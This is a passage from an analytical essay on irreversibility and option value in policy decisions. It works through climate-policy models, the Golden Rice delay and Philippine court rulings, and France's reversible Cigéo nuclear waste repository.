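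Ulph and Ulph reached a similar result by adding learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, they found that society should cut emissions less now if it expects to learn more about the damage, because the ability to adjust later outweighed the permanence of the gas. They were comparing a society that expects to learn with one that does not, and the first might still have good reason to make large cuts. Times Higher Education therefore greatly overstated the result when it reported it as a finding that cutting emissions "would be economically damaging".

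Ha-Duong took the opposite view, though less firmly than his conclusion suggests. He simplified climate policy to two decisions. Governments would first either cut emissions sharply before 2020 or stay close to business as usual. In 2020 they would learn how severe the damage was and aim to stabilise carbon dioxide at either 450 or 550 parts per million. He assumed that severe damage had a 10 percent chance of occurring and would be 7.8 times as large as mild damage. He also assumed a 4 percent discount rate and an energy system that takes about 50 years to adjust.

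In Ha-Duong's analysis, early cuts would cost 0.51 percent of 1990 world output more than delay if nobody expected to learn anything, and 0.26 percent more with learning. The difference, 0.25 percent of world output or about $50 billion, was the option value of early cuts. They had this value because they kept the lower target affordable, whereas a late start would require abrupt and expensive changes to reach it. The option value became negative when Ha-Duong assumed that the energy system could adjust in 20 years, and more than doubled when the assumed adjustment time was 200 years.

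The option value of early cuts was positive in six of his ten cases, but it never changed the decision. Delay was still cheaper where the option value was positive, and early cuts were still cheaper where it was negative. Learning mostly reduced the cost of a wrong initial choice. This is weak support for the priced version of the rule, because even a substantial option value did not affect the choice, although a model with more than two levels of early effort might have shown a change.

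Ha-Duong's assumption that the uncertainty would be resolved by 2020 also proved too hopeful. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5°C to 4°C, narrower than its 1990s range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Economists still disagree widely about how much damage such warming would do. Some of the most useful new information was about the cost of cutting emissions, and it came from cutting them. Solar power became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, largely because companies built so much of it. Ha-Duong had anticipated this kind of learning but left it out of his model. He also noted that scientists would learn little from extra emissions, because even the most drastic cuts then proposed would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million.

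Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, treats the problem as one of deciding when to exercise an option. Society can pay a sunk cost at any time to end emissions of a pollutant for good. Meanwhile, the yearly damage from each tonne already in the environment drifts up and down at random. If that damage has no expected trend, society should act once it reaches:

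threshold = m × k × r × (r + d)

Here *k* is the cost of permanently cutting emissions by one tonne a year, *r* is the discount rate and *d* is the share of the pollutant that disappears each year. The multiplier *m* is 1 when there is no uncertainty and rises as uncertainty grows. In Pindyck's example, *k* is $6,667, *r* is 4 percent and *d* is 2 percent, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis society should act once damage reaches $16. With the uncertainty he assumes, *m* is 2 and the threshold rises to $32. At the current damage of $20, acting now would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so society should wait.

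The sunk cost still favours waiting even if the pollutant never disappears. Setting *d* to zero lowers the threshold to about $21, which is still above $20. But this result follows from Pindyck's assumption that society can start the policy at any time and can never cancel it, which means uncertainty always favours waiting. Permanence increases the damage but does not affect the multiplier. Pindyck's numbers are illustrative and describe a generic pollutant, not carbon dioxide.

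### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For instance, a country that blocks nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal.

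Restricting the principle to irreversible harm does not obviously make it workable. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein observed that every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. Money spent on wind farms cannot also be spent on hospitals, and a year without a carbon tax cannot be recovered. A literal ban on irreversible choices would therefore rule out every climate policy, as well as having no policy.

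One reply is that losing an afternoon and losing an ice sheet are both irreversible, but only losing the ice sheet is serious. This does not justify the veto when both options risk large permanent losses.

Philosophers have offered narrower versions of the principle. Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what maximin secures, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which requires that the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. A plan to cut emissions that risked an economic collapse as bad as the warming it prevented would fail the test, while a gradually rising carbon tax would probably pass.

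Sunstein's own replacement consists of two principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should give extra attention to the worst case, partly because people tend to neglect such losses and politicians have reasons to delay spending on distant benefits. Both principles require regulators to count the downsides of precaution, including any irreversible harm it does. The principle for irreversible harm is therefore close to the priced version of the rule, while the principle for catastrophes goes further and sometimes allows maximin.

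Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also defend a limited version of the principle. They argue that irreversibility, prudence and dislike of unknown odds could each support precaution, but warn that interest groups can exploit scientific doubt, for example to justify protectionism. This abuse would be harder if advocates of precaution had to specify the option they want to preserve and what would be given up to preserve it.

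### How far an overshoot can be undone

When Gollier and colleagues dismissed negative emissions, few governments planned for them. Many published routes to limiting warming to 1.5°C now exceed that level and then remove enough carbon dioxide to cool the planet again. The United Nations Environment Programme reported in 2025 that average warming will very likely exceed 1.5°C within a decade. People who want to return to 1.5°C want to remove carbon dioxide that has already been emitted, so the constraint that seldom mattered in the older models may now bind.

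Carbon dioxide can be removed from the atmosphere, but reversing a tenth of a degree of warming would take roughly 220 billion tonnes of removal, on top of what is needed to offset continuing emissions. This figure is based on the IPCC's central estimate that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, the removal would cost $22 trillion. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimated current removal at about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it from planting and managing forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, contributed about 1.3 million tonnes.

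Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues concluded in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that nobody can be sure of bringing temperatures back down on the schedule that current plans assume. They estimated that guarding against stronger warming than expected would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They also found that cooling after a peak would reduce long-term risks, including sea-level rise, compared with holding the temperature steady. Late removal is therefore useful, but it is a poor substitute for emitting less.

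Lowering the temperature again would not reverse all of the damage. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, described a similar problem in polluted lakes, where trout may fail to return even after the water is clean because other fish have taken their place. Lilian Schuster and colleagues (2025) simulated the world's glaciers under warming that peaks at 3°C around 2150 and falls back to 1.5°C by 2300. In 2500 the glaciers would have lost about 11 percent more of their mass than if warming had never passed 1.5°C.

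Some losses might continue after the temperature had fallen. Tessa Möller and colleagues (2024) modelled four parts of the climate system that could tip into a different state: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic's overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. They estimated a 45 percent chance (range 23 to 71 percent) that at least one would tip by 2300 if current policies continued through this century, even if warming later fell back below 1.5°C. The range is wide, and the model is simple.

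Carbon removal makes emissions partly reversible, but at a high and uncertain cost. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that this can complicate the case for precaution. If people can repair environmental damage at a fixed cost per unit, the prospect of learning favours using the environment less where use is already heavy and more where it is light. He suggests that this may explain why serious scholars have disagreed about greenhouse gases. He reaches a firmer result for a planner who does not know whether a change can be reversed. That planner should make a smaller change than one who is sure it can be reversed, even if no new information will ever arrive.

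## Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice has added genes that make the grain a source of vitamin A. Its opponents fear that growing it could cause irreversible ecological damage. Its supporters point to children who go blind or die for lack of the vitamin. As with carbon dioxide, both acting and waiting risk permanent losses. But the people harmed by waiting are easier to count here, and two economists have estimated how serious the feared damage would have to be to justify the wait.

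### From the laboratory to the courts

The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg added genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. They first succeeded in 1999, according to *Golden Rice*, a short history of the project. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that more than 125 million children under five lack vitamin A. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

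The Philippines came closest to putting the rice into general use. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied in February 2017 to field-test the crop and have it cleared as food. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, protested within weeks. Regulators allowed field trials in May 2019 and use as food that December. On 21 July 2021 they issued a permit for commercial growing, which *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* describes as the first in the world. Farmers in selected provinces had started planting by late 2022, according to *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022), a bulletin from ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology.

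In October 2022 the opponents asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Their petition also covered Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from insects. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and had the Court of Appeals hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permits for both crops, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, as the journalist Jane Bautista reported.

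Philippine judges had used reversibility as an argument before. In 2015 the Supreme Court banned field trials of Bt eggplant, partly because it thought genetic contamination in such a biodiverse country would be "disastrous and irreversible". It withdrew the decision in 2016 because the trials had already ended, and added that their results might be useful to later research. In its 2024 order, the Court of Appeals gave less weight to what could be learned from trials. It stopped field testing as well as commercial growing until the parties had dealt with all safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. This made the uncertainty harder to resolve, because field tests are one of the main ways to learn how a crop affects its surroundings.

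PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the order was still in force and the Court was still reviewing it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The same article reports 741,000 hectares of genetically engineered corn in the Philippines, so the country has not rejected modified crops in general. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, HIZ039, which has extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants regulators to suspend HIZ039 too, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports.

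### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project is worth starting once its benefits exceed its costs. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that this sets the bar too low for a firm that cannot recover its costs, faces fluctuating benefits and is free to wait. Dixit and Pindyck later made the result a centrepiece of their book on investment. The firm should act only when

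V ≥ I × β/(β − 1)

Here *V* is the present value of the project's benefits, *I* is the irreversible cost, and β is a number greater than 1 that reflects the cost of waiting.

The rule comes from a trade-off between making a larger profit and getting it sooner. Suppose *V* rises and falls at random, and a firm waits to invest until *V* reaches a higher target, *V*\*. A dollar received when *V* reaches the target is worth (*V*/*V*\*)^β today, because the wait may be long and *V* may never get there. The plan is therefore worth (*V*\* − *I*)(*V*/*V*\*)^β. If *V* and *I* are both 100 and β is 2, investing now gains nothing. Waiting for 150 would bring a profit of 50, worth about 22 today, and waiting for 300 would bring a profit of 200, also worth about 22 today. The best target is 200, twice the cost, which would bring a profit of 100, worth 25 today.

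Three quantities determine β: the discount rate *r*, the volatility σ (how widely the benefits swing in a typical year) and the payout rate δ. The payout rate is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up by waiting a year. The formula is:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

In the standard example, *r* and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent. The terms in *r* − δ vanish and 2*r*/σ² is 2, so β is ½ + √2.25 = 2 and the benefit must be twice the cost. Pindyck's pollution example in the last section has a multiplier of 2 for the same reason. The multiple is sensitive to each quantity:

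| Discount rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Benefit needed per dollar of irreversible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | $3.73 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | $1.39 |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 1.41 | $3.41 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | $2.78 |

Greater volatility raises the hurdle because a firm that waits can invest if the news is good and hold off if it is bad. A higher payout rate lowers the hurdle because the firm gives up more income by waiting. An oil company can estimate volatility from decades of prices, but a regulator has no such record for a new crop, and the table shows how much the hurdle depends on the guess about volatility.

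### The largest irreversible cost worth tolerating

Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist, and several colleagues adapted this rule to modified crops. Some of a crop's effects stop when farmers stop growing it, such as higher yields and the price of the seed. Others remain, such as genes that have spread to wild relatives. Irreversible effects can also be good, and the ordinary version of the rule leaves those out. If *W* is the net reversible benefit and *R* the irreversible benefit, the largest irreversible cost that society should tolerate is

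I\* = R + W ÷ [β/(β − 1)]

Suppose a crop offers benefits of 100 and the multiple is 2. If all the benefits are reversible, society should accept irreversible costs of up to 50. If 74 of the 100 are irreversible, the limit rises to 87, and if all of them are, it rises to 100. The multiple is needed because reversible benefits may shrink after the irreversible costs have been incurred. A child whose sight is saved keeps it even if the crop later disappoints, so this kind of benefit offsets irreversible costs dollar for dollar.

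The formula slightly overvalues a crop like Golden Rice because it counts the irreversible benefits as secure from the first day, when they actually build up year by year. If a government withdrew the rice after three years, the children it had already protected would keep their sight, but later children would get no protection.

Solving for *I*\* gives the parties a threshold, like Krutilla's at Hells Canyon, so nobody has to put a price on contaminated wild rice. In 2004, Matty Demont, Wesseler and Eric Tollens calculated such a limit for sugar beet engineered to survive weedkiller, which the European Union was then keeping out. They found that the ban was justified if the average household valued the possible irreversible costs at about one euro a year or more. Both sides could then debate whether households valued those costs that highly, though many Europeans would probably have paid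 a euro to avoid modified beet whatever its actual risks.

### Ten years of delay in India

Wesseler and David Zilberman applied a related model to Golden Rice in India. They assumed that the government could have introduced the rice in 2002 and calculated the loss from the delay up to 2012. They measured health in disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Their benefit estimates came from the pessimistic scenario in earlier work by Alexander Stein and colleagues. In that scenario, the rice would save about 204,000 of the 2.3 million life-years that India loses to vitamin A deficiency each year, or 9 percent.

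Over ten years the loss comes to about 2 million life-years, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3 percent a year. Wesseler and Zilberman valued each life-year at $500, which they acknowledge is low. At that value, the rice was worth $2.76 billion if introduced in 2002 and $2.06 billion if introduced ten years later, so the delay cost $707 million. Roughly 74 percent of the health benefits were irreversible, because they came from preventing deaths and permanent eye damage.

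They then asked how large the government's fears must have been to make waiting sensible. In their model, the government suspects that the rice carries some further irreversible cost. It expects to learn the truth after an average of ten years and gives the suspicion an even chance of being wrong. If *G* is the feared cost, *h* the yearly chance that the answer arrives, *q* the probability that the fear is unfounded and μ the discount rate, the government should wait only if *G* is more than

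G\* = net benefit × [μ + (1 − q)h]/(μ + h)

With *h* at 0.1, *q* at 0.5 and μ at just under 3 percent, the fraction is 0.61 and the threshold is $1.7 billion, equivalent to $199 million a year for ten years. If the government could learn nothing by waiting, the threshold would be the full $2.76 billion. The prospect of learning therefore makes the government much more cautious, as expected from the priced version of the rule.

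The $1.7 billion makes more sense as an expected cost, such as a 50 percent chance of $3.4 billion in damage. Wesseler and Zilberman subtract the whole feared cost from the value of immediate release, even though they give it an even chance of being zero. Damage of only $1.7 billion, even if confirmed, would be less than the benefit of the rice, so the government would have no reason to refuse the rice. The model also adds reversible and irreversible benefits together before calculating the threshold, so the 74 percent figure does not affect the $1.7 billion, although it is relevant to who suffers from delay.

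Fears on this scale seem unreasonable when expressed in life-years, but less so when expressed in dollars per person. At $500 per life-year, the threshold equals an expected loss of 3.4 million healthy life-years. Nothing in the safety record suggests harm near that size, and food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States have since judged the rice as safe as ordinary rice. But $199 million a year is less than 20 cents for each person in India, and people might well pay that much to protect traditional varieties or farmers' control over seed. The amount per person is this small mainly because each life-year is valued at only $500. At $5,000, the threshold would be ten times higher.

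The model also shows how opponents can gain from raising new doubts shortly before a decision. If the government expects an answer within about a year instead of ten, the threshold falls to $1.42 billion, because a short wait costs little. Waiting once on these grounds is reasonable, but a government that hears a new objection every year, and expects to resolve each one within a year, can go on waiting indefinitely without any single decision looking like a mistake.

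### Doubts about the estimate

Critics question how much Golden Rice would help. Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms a day, but that figure assumed the child got no vitamin A from anything else. The rice's developers aim to supply 30 to 50 percent of the average vitamin A requirement of young children and of pregnant or nursing women in the Philippines, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice*. Later varieties contain much more beta-carotene than the first ones.

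A better objection, raised by the campaigning website Food Revolution Network, is that researchers had tested the rice only on well-nourished people. In one trial, published in 2012, the children ate balanced meals that drew 20 percent of their energy from fat, which helps the body absorb beta-carotene. Poor children often eat far less fat. Wesseler and Zilberman cited this trial as a sign that their estimate was too low, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015 over failures in ethical approval and consent. The retraction does not affect their main figures, which are based on Stein's older work. Opponents in the Philippines also cited an Indian study in which the beta-carotene broke down so quickly in storage that farmers would need to vacuum-pack their rice. A benefit of 9 percent allows for some of these problems, but probably not for all of them at once.

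Other remedies include vitamin capsules, fortified foods and more varied diets. MASIPAG argues more broadly about HIZ039 that poor nutrition stems from poverty and low wages, and it rejects "techno-fixes". Wesseler and Zilberman reply that the alternatives have been available for years without ending the deficiency. They cite estimates that Golden Rice would cost between $3.10 and $19.40 per life-year saved in India, much less than other methods. The rice and the capsules can also be used together. However, their estimate of the cost of delay holds India's burden of deficiency constant, so if other programmes reduced that burden over the decade, the cost was lower than they calculated.

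The most damaging criticism concerns the cause of the delay. Supporters have long blamed activists, and 133 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace in 2016 to end its campaign. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, question that account in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) reported that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of the rice that farmers already grew. If no farmer would have planted Golden Rice in 2002, approving it then could not have saved those 1.4 million life-years.

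Wesseler and Zilberman blame regulation for most of the delay. For example, regulators preferred that developers remove the antibiotic-resistance genes used as laboratory markers, which took years and, in the economists' view, made nobody safer. The delays caused by regulation are therefore hard to separate from those caused by breeding problems. Even so, PhilRice did not apply for trials of the current version until 2017, fifteen years after the start date of the economists' estimate. That estimate is best read as the cost of not having a working Golden Rice, whatever the reason, and only part of it can fairly be attributed to the opposition.

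Breeding problems cannot explain the delay since April 2024, when a court stopped farmers in the Philippines who were already growing the approved crop. The country's National Academy of Science and Technology objected that the decision "unnecessarily delays" innovations that were already overdue. Nobody knows how many Filipinos would have eaten the rice by now, so the harm from this delay is uncertain.

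### Who pays for waiting

A regulator that postpones approval can still approve the crop next year on the same terms. If it never does, few people will be able to prove that a particular child went blind as a result. Describing a ban as temporary makes it easy to miss that waiting causes irreversible harm to some of the people it is meant to protect.

A firm applying the investment rule gives up its own profits by waiting, so it has every reason to use the right payout rate. A regulator may overlook the loss from waiting because it falls on other people's health. If the regulator ignores that loss entirely, the payout rate in the standard example falls from 4 percent to zero, β falls from 2 to 1, and the multiple β/(β − 1) becomes infinite. No benefit, however large, would then justify approval, so even the priced version of the rule would amount to a veto.

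The Court of Appeals reached much the same position by demanding full scientific certainty, which is impossible for any crop. Under the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay protection from serious harm. Golden Rice is meant to provide such protection, so the declaration could just as easily have supported it.

Limited planting would have avoided some of this conflict. The Philippine system already required a crop to pass one stage before moving to the next, and the first farmers' fields could have shown whether the rice yielded well, kept its beta-carotene in storage and appealed to families. Regulators could have stopped the planting if it went badly, but they could not have recalled every saved seed or stray grain of pollen, and opponents are right to count that as a drawback. Rice mostly pollinates itself, which limits how far its genes spread,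 and planting in a few well-chosen places would have limited that spread further.

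## French nuclear waste and reversibility required by law

Philippine judges cited possible permanent harm as a reason to stop a crop. The French parliament faced a similar fear about burying nuclear waste, but accepted burial on condition that the decision could be reversed for at least a century. The planned repository, Cigéo, is a test of whether a promise of reversibility can settle a dispute that has divided experts and the public since the 1980s.

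Andra, France's national waste agency, wants to put 83,000 cubic metres of radioactive waste in Cigéo, a repository in a layer of clay 500 metres below ground near Bure, in eastern France. About half of this waste already exists. Cigéo would take the residues of spent reactor fuel, melted into glass, and long-lived intermediate-level waste such as the metal parts of fuel assemblies. Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, report that these two kinds of waste make up 3 percent of the volume of France's radioactive waste and 99 percent of its radioactivity. Maxime Amblard, a deputy on leave from the reactor builder Framatome, and Daniel Salmon, a senator, wrote the report for parliament's science and technology office.

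### From protest to a legal requirement

In the late 1980s Andra began work at several possible burial sites and met strong local protest. The government halted the work on 9 February 1990, as Vie publique's *Traitement des matières et déchets radioactifs dans les discours publics* recounts, and the prime minister asked the deputy Christian Bataille to assess the alternatives.

His work led to the Act of 30 December 1991. Its first article, printed in the Journal officiel's *Loi no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991* (1992), requires the management of such waste to take into account "the rights of future generations". Parliament put off a decision on burial and ordered 15 years of research along three lines, which the radiation-protection centre CEPN lists as separating long-lived elements and transmuting them into less troublesome ones, "reversible or irreversible" disposal in deep rock, and long-term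 storage at the surface. The sociologist Yannick Barthe argued in *Le Pouvoir d'indécision* (2006) that keeping several options open made a technical programme a political question again.

In 2006 parliament chose deep disposal. Deputies from left and right proposed amendments, kept in the records of the Assemblée nationale, calling for the word "reversible" and for a later law to set the conditions for reversibility. The Act of 28 June 2006 did not define reversibility, but it required any repository licence to set a minimum period for it, "as a precaution", of at least a hundred years.

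The Act of 25 July 2016 defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations "either to continue building and then operating the successive sections of a repository" or to reassess earlier choices and change how the waste is managed. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who then chaired the science office, told deputies that this would let people stop, continue or modify the project for 100 years. Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the bill, warned of a "woolly" definition. The Senate's text also barred the nuclear regulator from authorising full operation of any repository that did not guarantee reversibility.

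The 2016 Act also postponed parliament's decision. Before the Act, the government could license the repository only after parliament had passed a further law. Now it can do so by decree, without needing a vote from the deputies and senators of the 2020s. Parliament will instead vote after a pilot phase, around 2060, and again before final closure, around 2150.

Local environmental groups challenged the law because it guarantees reversibility for only a century. In its *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, accepted that parliament must not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. But it upheld the law, finding that the reversibility period, the pilot phase and the later votes were sufficient safeguards.

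### How Cigéo would keep the choice open

The 2016 Act divides reversibility into four parts. Andra must build gradually, so that each new section can differ from the last. It must be able to vary the pace of operation, for example by sealing a section later than planned. It must be able to adapt the design if energy policy changes the kind or amount of waste, and to take waste packages out again.

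Andra would first rehearse with inactive packages, then bring in radioactive ones from about 2050 and the hottest waste from about 2080. At the end of the pilot phase, Andra would report its results, the regulator and an independent scientific commission would comment, and the government would have to present a bill adjusting the conditions of reversibility. According to Anccli (2025), the association of local information committees, Cigéo is the only French nuclear site whose continuation depends on a later parliamentary decision. Andra must also review its application of the reversibility rules at least every five years.

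Taking packages out would be difficult. Remote-controlled machines would push the high-level waste into horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long. Clay slowly squeezes any hole dug in it, so the tubes must resist that pressure for over a century, and the gaps around each package must stay wide enough for a machine to grip it. The packages will also rust, though Andra's engineers told visiting members of parliament that robots could clean off the rust before removal.

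Around 2010, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, developed a scale that describes how retrieving waste gets harder as a repository fills and closes.

| Level | Where the package is | What retrieval would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before burial | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | In an open cell underground | Running the emplacement process backwards |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Breaking the seal first |
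| 4 | In a sealed zone with filled tunnels | Digging out and supporting the tunnels again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Sinking new shafts or ramps from the surface |
| 6 | In the distant future, with decayed containers | Mining the waste along with the rock around it |

Each higher level on the scale makes the waste more expensive to retrieve but increases passive safety, meaning protection that needs no maintenance or supervision. Over Cigéo's century of operation, the waste packages would move from level 2 towards level 4. Closing the repository would move them to level 5 and end the legal guarantee of reversibility, although a determined government could still dig them up.

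### Licensing and cost

Andra applied for a licence in January 2023. In its *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the regulator, ASNR, found the safety case mature enough for this stage but asked that, before operation, more work be done on fire, explosion, the tunnel seals and waste set in bitumen, which can burn. A public inquiry from 18 May to 16 July 2026 drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The inquiry commission came out in favour. When its opinion became public in mid-September, the government had not yet issued the decree that would authorise construction.

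The official estimate of Cigéo's cost is €33.36 billion at January 2025 prices, spread over 151 years from 2016, according to the public debate commission, CNDP (2026). Amblard and Salmon give €37 billion, but the ministerial order uses the lower figure. EDF's *Ministerial order assessing the industrial reference cost of the Cigéo project* explains that the nuclear operators must set money aside on the basis of this order, and that the tax included in it is still provisional. The previous official figure, from 2016, was €25 billion, but a director at Orano, one of the companies that will pay, told Amblard and Salmon that the increase was only 15 percent after inflation. Andra's earlier estimates rose much more, from at most €16.5 billion in 2005 to around €36 billion in 2009, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE (2025).

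The official total does not show how much is spent on reversibility. Some of that spending would be hard to separate, since strong packages and stable tunnels also protect workers. But reversibility clearly adds to the cost, because cheaper designs would make the site less reversible. In *Avis n° 2025-AV-012* (2025), on the cost estimate, the regulator ASNR warned that some of the cost-saving designs Andra is studying could make stored packages harder to retrieve, and refused to accept those designs as a basis for the estimate.

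### What a later choice is worth

The main argument for reversibility is that people alive today used the electricity and should not make every decision about the waste for later generations. Those generations may know more or weigh the risks differently, and they should be able to correct any mistake Andra has made.

As at Hells Canyon, the option has value only if someone could learn something that would change the decision. One possibility is a better treatment for the waste, but the prospects are poor. Transmutation works only in small experiments and, even in theory, would apply only to a family of heavy elements called the minor actinides. Their volume in a package of high-level waste is 15 to 20 times smaller than that of the fission products, the fragments left when atoms split. Nobody expects to apply transmutation to waste already set in glass. In March 2026 an official committee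 on alternatives found none that was "realistic" and advised against delaying disposal to look for one.

A fault in the repository seems a more likely reason to retrieve waste. Seals may leak, hydrogen may build up in the cells, or a batch of packages may prove defective. Engineers can discover some of these problems only by building and using the tunnels, which is the purpose of the pilot phase.

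The value of retrievability also depends heavily on when such a fault is discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that retrievability adds 1 percent to the cost of Cigéo, or about €334 million spent today, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that people will want to remove the waste. The table shows how much they would have to gain from retrieval, after paying for it, to justify the €334 million.

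| When the need appears | Discount rate of 2% | Discount rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| In 30 years | €6 billion | €11 billion |
| In 100 years | €24 billion | €169 billion |

On these assumptions, retrievability is much easier to justify for the pilot phase than for the end of the century. Many philosophers would object to discounting the interests of people not yet born, and without discounting the required gain would be €3.3 billion in every case. The parties disagree about how to value the distant future, among other things, and until they agree on it the priced version of the rule gives no clear answer.

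Later generations must also be free to act on what they learn. The CNDP (2026) found that participants in recent debates doubted this. They asked what reversibility could mean without another way to manage the waste, and feared that money already spent would create a "path effect" that kept their descendants from considering alternatives. This could happen even if their descendants reasoned correctly about sunk costs. Initial construction should cost about €9.7 billion, which leaves roughly €24 billion to pay. An equally safe alternative costing €28 billion would be cheaper than Cigéo today, but more expensive than completing Cigéo once the first section was built, even before counting the cost of removing any waste. When Parliament votes in about 2060, the cost comparison will already have shifted towards continuing.

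### The case for closing sooner

Retrievability also reduces safety. Once Andra has sealed the repository, the clay contains the waste. In Andra's model, the dose to people at the surface peaks in about 710,000 years at 0.00052 millisieverts a year, about 1/1,900 of the legal limit. Matthias Niemeyer, a German chemist hired by the local information committee to check part of the model, thought some of its assumptions were too favourable. For instance, Swiss and German regulators use conversion factors about eight times as high for the dose that people receive through the environment. But he considered his objections secondary to the overall safety case.

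Before closure, safety depends on people and machines. Amblard and Salmon found general agreement that the century or more of operation is the most dangerous period. Bitumen packages make up about 18 percent of the inventory, and open tunnels contain oxygen that could feed a fire. Radiation also breaks down material in some packages and releases hydrogen, so Andra has to ventilate the cells to prevent explosions. Workers could drop packages during retrieval and would be exposed to radiation. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the scientific commission, insists that any retrieval must therefore be justified. Andra likewise treats retrievability as a means and would require retrieval to offer some advantage over leaving the waste in place. Amblard and Salmon acknowledge that some people will find this contrary to the spirit of the law.

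A longer open period also increases the chance that war or economic collapse interrupts the work. Andra has promised to study what would happen if people abandoned the repository while it was still operating, and whether it could be closed early. Abandonment is the worst outcome for a reversible repository, because nobody would be left to reverse earlier decisions and the seals would not yet be in place.

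A generation that keeps the freedom to retrieve the waste must also pay to guard it, ventilate the tunnels and train people to run the machines. The state's nuclear safety institute made this argument in 2013 against storing waste at the surface indefinitely, which would be easier to reverse than burial. Surface stores need constant maintenance and periodic rebuilding, and the institute thought it wrong to impose that work on later generations when a permanent solution was within reach. A veto on irreversible choices would impose such upkeep on every later generation, because it would forbid closing a repository.

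The French compromise lets perhaps four generations choose whether to reverse disposal, after which the choice ends, though the waste stays radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years. This is defensible if most of the useful lessons come early, as they probably will for seals and packages. It is less defensible if all future generations have a right to decide.

### Two attempts to take waste back

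France has already broken one promise of reversible storage. StocaMine, a store for toxic but non-nuclear waste in an Alsatian potash mine, opened in 1999 under the 1991 Act. The Sénat's text of that law required operators to remove such waste when their permit expired, but allowed a later law to permit unlimited storage. A fire ended deliveries in 2002. Amblard and Salmon report that reversal failed because there were no reliable records of where the waste was, the containers had decayed and the tunnels were closing in. Some of those involved had also encouraged the public to think of the storage as temporary. Contractors later removed most of the mercury waste, but about 42,000 tonnes of other waste remained underground, and in 2023 the state authorised its indefinite storage.

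Germany, by contrast, had no plan to recover the nuclear waste it put in Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony. Between 1967 and 1978 workers placed about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there, tipping many of the drums down slopes and covering them with salt. Brine has been entering the mine since 1988, and the rock is unstable. In 2013 the German parliament ordered the operator to take the waste out before closing the mine, unless retrieval would put workers or the public at unacceptable risk.

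The operator must first dig a new shaft, develop machines that can handle crushed drums and build a storage facility at the surface. Its 2020 plan aimed to start retrieval in 2033 and estimated the cost up to that point at about €3.35 billion, or some €71,000 for each of the mine's 47,000 cubic metres of waste. The operator would then still have to retrieve the waste, repackage it and find another place for it.

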